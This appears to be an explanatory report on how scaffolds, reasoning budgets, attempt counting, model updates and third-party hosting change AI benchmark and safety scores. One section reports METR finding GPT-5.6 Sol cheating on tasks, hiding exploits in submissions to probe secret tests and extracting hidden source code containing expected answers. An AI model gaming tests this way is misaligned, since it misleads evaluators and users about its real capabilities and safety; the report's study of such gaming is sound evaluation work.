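The two figures that news reports usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings because each is the harness's best result. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Astra also cost less to run with the Provider Adapter at every setting, including $17,332 against $26,098 at the maximum. More reasoning mostly raised the score with the Standard harness, perhaps because it helped the model reconstruct what it had lost, but the model had little left to gain with the Provider Adapter.

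The differences METR lists between its scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex are helper agents, prompts and a file editor, none of which concerns whether the model can remember its own reasoning. The type of task probably matters too. An agent repairing a program leaves most of its progress in the files, so it can reread them if it loses its place. On ARC-AGI-3, the most valuable progress is an understanding of the rules, and an agent with no record of it must use more actions or more reasoning to get it back.

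A score also doesn't depend on the scaffold alone. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so Astra worked far better under the same handicap. ARC Prize found that Astra kept unusually precise notes in its own compact notation, recording objects, rules and planned moves. Scores under the Standard harness therefore depend partly on how well a model decides what to write down.

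OpenAI announced Astra with a score of 99.9%, and many people compared it with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the technology site made this comparison in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also notes that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

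Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent toolkit, has since reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own test using its harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. If its developers could study the games first, they could have built part of the solution into the prompts or tools, as with the specialised scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The result is much weaker evidence about Opus 5 than ARC Prize's two scores are about Astra.

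ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a path, fighting guards and predicting their patrols. The human players didn't have these tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scaffold may also affect whether the model cheats. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in ReAct. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

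METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from one model's results in a single evaluation. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the tasks set no useful upper limit on the estimate. Discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most here.

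How a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take an expert 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% (3 out of 5) if the tester discards those attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% time horizon is therefore below 16 hours by the first rule and above it by the other two. On shorter tasks, where a model nearly always succeeds anyway, the choice of rule would hardly matter.

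The rules for scoring cheating resemble those for requests that a safety filter blocks. But a blocked model never had the chance to finish, whereas a model that cheated chose a shortcut, and the tester doesn't know whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it could not, which is cautious for someone claiming that the model is capable but less cautious for someone claiming that it is safe. A customer who wants working software would also count a cheat as a failure. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy a flawed test, which is a real and worrying skill but not the one a time horizon is supposed to measure.

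METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, in addition to the model's own tendencies. Urging the model to get the highest possible score could encourage shortcuts, while spelling out the rules could discourage them. Scaffolds with web access can also let an agent find the answers online. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had done this, using either the published dataset or a paper.

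If METR is right about prompts, the 11.3-hour figure could rise or fall in another scaffold without any change in what the model can do. Suppose a stricter prompt had led the model in the invented example to solve three of its five cheated tasks honestly. Its score under METR's standard rule would have doubled from 30% to 60%. Measuring this effect for Sol would require rerunning the same tasks with different prompts.

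Evaluators still struggle with long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### A common scaffold or the developer's own

ARC Prize argues for a common scaffold. If every model gets the same minimal interface, no company gains from better engineering around its model, and a difference between two scores is easier to attribute to the models. An evaluator that writes the scaffold can also keep it unchanged for the next model. ARC Prize adds that a truly general intelligence should be able to solve ARC Prize's games with such an interface.

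OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the developer's settings. It trains its models to reason privately, to keep that reasoning in the conversation and to continue from a summary when the conversation gets too long, and ChatGPT and Codex work this way. A scaffold that removes these features tests the model in conditions it was not trained for and customers rarely meet. OpenAI also says that ARC-AGI-3 was not the first public benchmark where a generic harness dropped its models' reasoning and produced surprisingly low scores. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show that the effect is real.

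Both positions have a weakness. A shared scaffold holds the software constant, but that software may suit one model better than another, as the web browsing results and METR's preliminary tests of ReAct and Triframe both suggest. If each model runs in its developer's scaffold, such as Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex, the evaluation compares two products, and a new release of either scaffold can change the result while the model stays the same.

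The right scaffold depends partly on the purpose of the test. For a purchasing decision, the developer's scaffold is closer to what the buyer will use. For a claim that one company's model is better than another's, Hardy and colleagues recommend running the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. For a dangerous capability, the worst case matters. An attacker can choose or build whatever scaffold works best, so finding nothing with one scaffold is weak evidence of safety. METR's comparisons make that evidence somewhat stronger for software tasks with 2025 models, since two well-funded alternative scaffolds did no better.

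ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them clearly, which is the simplest solution for evaluators who can afford it. Running Astra in two harnesses at six reasoning settings cost about $359,000, mostly because of the range of settings. The two runs at the maximum setting, one in each harness, cost about $43,000 together.

### The setup guide for Codex

OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol. With such a guide, an evaluator can run the developer's scaffold on its own computers, with its own tasks, logs and scoring, and the developer has less reason to object afterwards that the evaluator misconfigured it.

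METR's February comparison shows the kind of problem such a guide might prevent. METR started from ready-made versions of Claude Code and Codex for its test software, then had to add messages about the remaining token budget and retries for requests that timed out. It still called its versions rough and thought prompts urging the agents not to give up early could improve their scores moderately. A developer could have told METR in advance which settings mattered. On ARC-AGI-3, two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points, and an outsider who didn't know about them could have mistaken the lower score for a lack of ability.

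A guide gives the developer influence over the result. If it includes prompts, they may affect cheating as well as performance, and a developer has an interest in prompts that make its model look both capable and well behaved. METR doesn't describe the guide's contents or say whether it used the guide for its three estimates, and the cheating rate it compares with other models' rates comes from ReAct. An evaluator can limit the developer's influence by using its own scaffold for the main result, running the recommended setup on the same tasks, and publishing both scores with the settings. For Sol, this would also have let METR test its suspicion about prompts by comparing how often the model cheated in Codex and in ReAct.

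## How do reasoning effort and token budgets move a score?

The scaffold determines how a model spends its tokens, and the evaluator sets how many it can spend. A bigger allowance buys more computation while the model answers, known as inference compute, and leaves the weights unchanged. Testers can buy it in five ways:

| Setting | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | More hidden reasoning before each reply | "Max" on GPT-5.6, one level above "xhigh" |
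| Token limit | More steps in one attempt | AISI's 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" |
| Repeated submissions | More answers within one attempt | Up to 999 in a study by AISI |
| Parallel runs | Several lines of work on the same problem | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Subagents | Several agents coordinated on one job | "Ultra" on GPT-5.6, four agents by default |

### Effort, time and extra agents in GPT-5.6

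OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam by 13.1 points with its best score and by 11.4 points at medium effort, so higher effort added only 1.7 points. Effort mattered much more for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at least in the Standard harness.

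Time limits also affect scores. On ExploitGym, where agents turn real software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 24.9% with two hours per task and 33.7% with six. The post's text compares GPT-5.5's 15.1% with Sol's two-hour score, but its results table lists it beside the six-hour score, so Sol's score is about 1.6 times GPT-5.5's in the text and 2.2 times in the table.

The effect of a time limit also depends on how fast the endpoint responds. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an alpha version of its API that is faster than the public one. It estimates that some runs that finished within the limits would have exceeded them at public speeds. An outside tester using the public endpoint with the same two-hour limit could therefore get a lower score.

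The post also compares Sol working alone with Sol in ultra mode:

| Test | Sol, one agent | Sol, ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding software flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, ultra raised the score by 3.1 points, eliminating 28% of the failures. AISI used 86 tasks from the previous version of the test, and if the new version is about as large, 3.1 points is fewer than three tasks. If four agents attempted each task independently, each with an 88.8% chance of success, all four would fail on only about 0.02% of tasks (0.112⁴ ≈ 0.0002). The much smaller gain suggests that the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, that they divide up the work instead of repeating it, or that the system doesn't always select the right result.

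Readers can easily miss which setting produced a score. The post's text credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with 92.2% on BrowseComp, but that is the ultra result. OpenAI also measures ultra's speed by the main agent alone but includes all the agents in its token and cost totals, so a chart of score against time leaves out much of the extra computation.

### AISI's study of inference budgets

The most systematic evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. All runs used high reasoning effort and the same simple scaffold, which summarised the history when it grew too long, let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and stopped when the model kept repeating itself. Each model tried each task ten times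 and learned whether each answer was correct in only five of those attempts. The researchers added earlier AISI results on two cyber tests, which cover a partly different set of models.

To draw a curve, they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first produced a correct answer. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 0.8 million, 3 million and 6 million tokens. The success rate is 20% at a budget of 1 million, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. A single set of long runs thus gives a score for every smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, recommends the same method because it keeps the model and the attempt constant. But an agent that knows it has only 1 million tokens might work differently from one with 10 million, so the low end of the curve may be slightly wrong.

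The table compares the usual published budget for each benchmark with AISI's. The last column divides the score gain by the size of the budget increase, because AISI multiplied some budgets much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
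| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench looks saturated in the fourth column but not in the fifth. AISI raised the token budget there by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores stayed flat even though AISI multiplied the budget by 625. The FrontierMath result is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

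On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the two that had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

A low token budget can also hide part of the progress between model generations. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models generally kept improving. The newer models mostly solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, but they didn't consistently need fewer tokens.

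AISI's own trend figures may have this problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. For that estimate, AISI assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one-twentieth of the limit on the 71 hacking tasks. AISI has since acknowledged that estimates at lower budgets were probably too conservative. If newer models benefit more from extra tokens, the estimated doubling time may also be too long.

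More spending doesn't always raise a score, though. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, which tests defensive investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

#### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester can also divide a fixed budget among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that used a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. The ten short attempts scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam (60.6% against 41.7%) and HealthBench (78.4% against 50.1%), where the model only answers questions. The gain was only 3 to 6 points on the software and mathematics benchmarks, where an attempt needs time to build on its earlier work.

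On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who replaced long runs with many short ones would understate these models' performance, even if the total number of tokens were the same.

### Recognising a success

Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of its attempts. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

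1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts is right helps users only if they can tell which attempt worked. A user who picks one of the ten answers at random is still right only 20% of the time.

Many users can check answers, but not perfectly. Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time, and a user's check accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. Each attempt then passes 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), and half of the answers that pass are correct. A user who takes the first answer to pass will be right about 50% of the time, and making more attempts won't improve that.

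McFadyen and colleagues found similar limits. In their main results, a model succeeds if any of its submissions is correct. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. Telling a model whether its answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

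Attempts are rarely independent. If an agent always solves two tasks in ten and never solves the other eight, its average is 20% however often it tries. AISI's results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI published in the model's system card, fall between that case and full independence. On expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 66.7% of the time with one attempt and 90.5% with five. If every task had been equally difficult, five attempts would have given 99.6%. GPT-5.4 went from 52.4% to 71.4%, when equal difficulty would have given 97.6%. The margins of error are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, which would mean that GPT-5.5 failed two tasks on all five attempts and GPT-5.4 failed six.

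The scores in that card follow different rules for counting attempts. OpenAI's hacking challenges allow 12 attempts, while CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, measures success on a single attempt. In the cyber range tests, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, but under this rule a model that completes a scenario only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of passing it (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56). *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a best-of-several score can't be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score on a fixed budget.

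### GPT-5.5 as a stand-in for GPT-5.5 Pro

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with a setting that uses parallel computation. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. A later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, adds two comparisons:

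| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats | Below 80% | 81.67% | 80%, the expert baseline |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% | A 30-point rise from GPT-5.4's 30.97% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | 0.4% | 0.0% | 30% |
| DNA design | 13.82% | 16.5% | 90% |

GPT-5.5 is a good stand-in for GPT-5.5 Pro on tests where it scores close to zero, such as protein binding, because parallel runs would produce few successes. It is also good enough where it scores close to the maximum, which is why OpenAI didn't run Pro on its hacking challenges.

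GPT-5.5 is a weaker stand-in for Pro when the model succeeds some of the time. In biochemistry, Pro scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 and 8.3 points higher than GPT-5.4. The rise from GPT-5.4 is well below OpenAI's 30% threshold, which OpenAI counts in points. In relative terms, Pro's score rose 27% from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.5's rose 4%.

The test of hands-on knowledge has 60 questions, so 81.67% is 49 correct answers, one more than the expert baseline. Exceeding the baseline had no practical effect because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High risk in biology. In a field where the risk category was still undecided, one more correct answer could have changed the decision.

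OpenAI used larger budgets for its most important cyber decision, whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level. It ran the model on real, hardened software with a lot of parallel computation and automated checks of the results. The model found promising flaws but produced no complete working attack. This test is better evidence about Pro than a single-agent score would be.

The effect on refusals is harder to judge. Suppose GPT-5.5 gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests of some kind, and Pro writes eight drafts and keeps one. If Pro keeps the most complete draft, and a harmful draft always looks more complete than a refusal, its rate would be 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸). If Pro preferred cautious drafts, the rate would be almost zero. OpenAI's card doesn't describe how Pro combines its parallel work, so outsiders would have to run the same refusal tests on both settings to find out which case is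 closer.

### A typical user's budget and an attacker's

For its August card, OpenAI ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because those settings account for the vast majority of usage. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to get an upper bound. This division is sensible, but the safety results don't show how safely the model answers people who choose high effort.

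A claim about a typical user should rest on one attempt at the default effort, scored on the model's final answer. Programmers are a partial exception because they can test the code and try again. An ultra score applies to a smaller group, since at launch ultra was available in ChatGPT Work only to Pro and Enterprise customers and in Codex to subscribers on Plus and higher plans.

A well-funded attacker can afford much more than a benchmark usually allows. At Sol's list price of $5 per million input tokens, an attempt on "The Last Ones" that used all 100 million tokens as fresh input would cost $500, and twenty such attempts would cost $10,000. Reused input costs a tenth as much, while output costs $30 per million tokens. The attacker may also be able to make up for a weaker model with more inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research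 non-profit MIRI, estimates that compensating for a tenfold reduction in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, although the trade-off varies by task.

A best-of-20 score suits the case where someone develops an attack on their own copy of a program, because they can fail 19 times in private and immediately see when the twentieth attempt works. In a live network, each failure may alert the defenders, so the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant. OpenAI gives a similar reason for scoring CVE-Bench on single attempts.

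To show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, an evaluator needs to test it with a token budget as large as an attacker's and find that success has stopped rising as the budget grows. If success is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was for all ten models on AISI's hacking tasks, the score is only a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

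## Does one model name always return the same system?

An evaluator chooses its token budget and can record it, but has less control over which system a model name refers to, because the developer or hosting company can change that system after release.

### How the system behind a name changes

Providers use two kinds of model name. A snapshot name, which often includes a date, refers to one saved set of weights. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without telling the caller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

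A snapshot name fixes only the weights. Anthropic revises the system prompt in its apps without renaming the model, and it replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch. A provider can also start serving a quantised copy to save money, or introduce a fault into the software that runs the model.

One name can refer to two models on the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. The two versions scored similarly on two difficult biology tests (7.6% for July and 5.27% for August on predicting which proteins bind; 13.7% for July and 12.55% for August on DNA design). OpenAI didn't run its AI self-improvement tests on the August version because the two had performed similarly on other tests, so the August version's rating in that area is based partly on the July version's results.

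OpenAI had also updated GPT-5.5 Instant, previously ChatGPT's everyday model, in May and June without changing its version number. The table shows the share of replies on deliberately difficult tests that complied with OpenAI's policies. System-level safeguards were off for at least the last three rows.

| Test | Original | May update | June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in simulated conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
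| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% |
| Hate | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

The failure rate in the self-harm conversations fell from 16.1% to 3.3%, but the model's name stayed the same. An outside team that tested the original model and published in July would have reported a failure rate about five times the current one.

### Comparisons with older models

A new system card usually compares the new model with its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Suppose a model scored 80% at launch, its latest snapshot scores 85%, and its successor scores 88%. The new card shows a gain of 3 points, which is what a customer who switches today would get. A reader who uses the older model's original card would find a gain of 8 points,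 which is the progress since that model's launch.

OpenAI also warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, in the June preview card and 54.0 in the August card. The August test probably used much less reasoning, because the August card compares Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant (38.4), while the June card compares it with GPT-5.5 (51.8). The change in weights may therefore have had little to do with the lower score.

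### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to work out step by step whether each of 1,000 whole numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a gap of 9 points instead of 33. Much of the drop came from how the model responded to this common prompting technique. An evaluator who reused an old prompt on the new snapshot could have mistaken the change for a loss of ability.

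*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized the study's first version for testing only prime numbers, which meant that a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4's March version nearly always guessed "prime" and its June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that neither could do the task. They also objected that the study counted code as a failure if the reply contained any extra text, without checking whether the code was correct.

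A later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the drop remained. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they are composite. A model that used only this rule and answered "prime" for every other number would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% in total, the same as GPT-4's March score. The match may be a coincidence, since Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. But the score could have come from this shortcut, so it is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes.

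The critics argued that a model's capabilities come from pretraining and stay largely the same, while cheaper later training changes its behaviour. That distinction is weaker now that developers use reinforcement learning to build capabilities after pretraining.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider can also change a model's answers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded some of Claude's responses in August and September 2025.

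| Fault | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began deploying the fix on 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers sometimes favoured very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August – 2 September |
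| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The effect depended on which platform a customer used. The first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service it affected at most 0.18% of requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. Two evaluators who tested Sonnet 4 on the same day, one through Anthropic and one through Google, could have got different results.

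The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests per attempt and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as they were at first. If the requests were independent, about 80% of attempts would include at least one response from the wrong server (1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80). With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of attempts would be affected, but every response in them would come from the wrong server. The evaluator would see a few very poor attempts, which look much like ordinary failures.

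Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, which Anthropic blames on noisy tests and the model's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. If a model normally solves 60% of tasks but only 30% when the wrong server answers, sending 16% of attempts to the wrong server lowers its score by about 5 points, to 55%. The standard error with 100 attempts is also about 5 points, so one test would seldom reveal the fault. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on its production systems.

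Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users could not have told from the answers whether these faults or deliberate savings had lowered the quality. An evaluator who tested Claude that summer can compare the test dates with those in the postmortem and in the incident log, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), but Anthropic did not publish the full explanation until six weeks after the first fault began.

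### The same open weights on different hosts

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so several companies may host the same model and sell access to it under one name. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began checking companies that host its models after users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the cases to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts.

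One of Moonshot's checks replays a fixed set of prompts and looks at tool calls. A tool call has to follow an exact format, or the scaffold can't run it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025, including these:

| Where the model ran | Tool calls | In the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |
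| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 98.96% |
| GMICloud | 1,850 | 95.95% |
| vLLM (free serving software) | 2,128 | 87.22% |
| Parasail | 2,108 | 87.14% |

Small error rates add up in agent tasks. If an agent needs 20 correct calls in a row, a host with 98.96% accuracy succeeds 81% of the time and a host with 87.14% accuracy succeeds 6% of the time. Real scaffolds often let the model try again, so the actual gap would be smaller, but retries use up the token budget.

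Some of these errors come from the chat template, which arranges messages and tool descriptions into the text that the model reads. An evaluator can therefore have the right weights and still give the model badly formatted input. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls, advises users to choose copies of the model with updated chat templates.

The check also compares when each host's model calls a tool, combining missed and unnecessary calls into one score. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* says the reference answers were recorded from Moonshot's own API. The pass mark is only about 73%, presumably because even the official model doesn't make the same choice every time. Moonshot is not a neutral judge, since it also sells access to the model and so competes with the hosts it grades.

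METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its time-horizon chart on 19 November 2025, four days after Moonshot's table. To test an open model, METR has to find a host with "stable, correct inference" that also promises not to retain any data, because METR's tasks are private. The data requirement may rule out some of the most accurate hosts. METR's update log lists the model but not its host, although the host is as much a part of the tested configuration as the scaffold is.

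### Checking with fixed questions

The simplest way to detect a change is to repeat the same questions. Before its main test, the evaluator sends a set of probe questions twice in quick succession and counts how many answers differ. This gives a baseline, since a model often answers the same question differently. The evaluator then repeats the questions during and after the main test and checks whether more answers differ than the baseline predicts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen and colleagues measured baselines of 2.8% and 7.0%.

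Suppose the baseline rate of disagreement is 7% and the evaluator has 200 probe questions. If the system has not changed, the evaluator should expect about 14 changed answers, and 21 or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If an update raised the true rate to 12%, a check with a threshold of 21 would catch it about three times in four. It would usually miss a rise to 8%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier drift studies because none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

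Probe questions reveal only changes that affect the answers to those questions. A set of mathematics problems may miss a new cyber filter, and questions with short answers may miss a fault that appears only in long ones. Moonshot therefore includes a mathematics test with very long outputs, which can expose damage from quantisation that shorter tests miss. Rare faults are hard to catch with any set. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 200 separate probes would have hit a wrong server only once or twice. A dishonest provider could also recognise a public set of questions and use the right model only for those.

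### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs no correct answers. It asks whether two collections of text could have come from the same system. With its usual settings, the test works like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the real task, and fix the maximum length and the randomness of the answers.
2. Collect about 250 answers from a trusted copy of the model and 250 from the endpoint.
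3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two collections from the average similarities.
5. Mix the two collections, split them at random many times, and see how often a random split produces a distance at least as large.

The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the endpoint − 2 × similarity between them

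Suppose two reference answers to one prompt match at 20% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 24%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 20%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.04. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance that large, the p-value is about 0.008, and the evaluator has good reason to think the systems differ.

In simulations, the test detected a range of changes, including quantisation and hidden watermarks, with a median success rate of 77.4%. It always detected when another model had replaced the original, except when both were from the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing weights stored at 16 bits from the same weights stored at 32 bits.

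The researchers then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine. Eleven endpoints differed from both. At the error rate they set, they would have expected fewer than one false positive.

| Host | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 |
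| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 0 |

Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses the connection. It also says no provider saw the results before publication. The researchers published their code and data, so others can repeat the test.

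A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distances and accuracy on a coding test. A flag also doesn't identify the cause of the difference, and a pass doesn't prove that the weights match. Together passed even though it had disclosed that it used quantisation.

An outsider has no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with the endpoint. Comparing the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones would show whether the system has changed since then, but not whether the earlier system matched the model that AISI or METR tested before release. The developer could give evaluators a reference sample of answers from the final checkpoint, which would be much easier than sharing the weights.

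### Swapping only some of the answers

A provider that wants to save money could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Unlike the fallbacks that Anthropic discloses, such a swap would leave no trace in the response. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested the method of Gao and colleagues on such mixed outputs. For smaller models with quantised substitutes, the method detected the swap less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. The researchers also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, because different serving software produces slightly different text. The test can therefore also flag a host that has not swapped the model.

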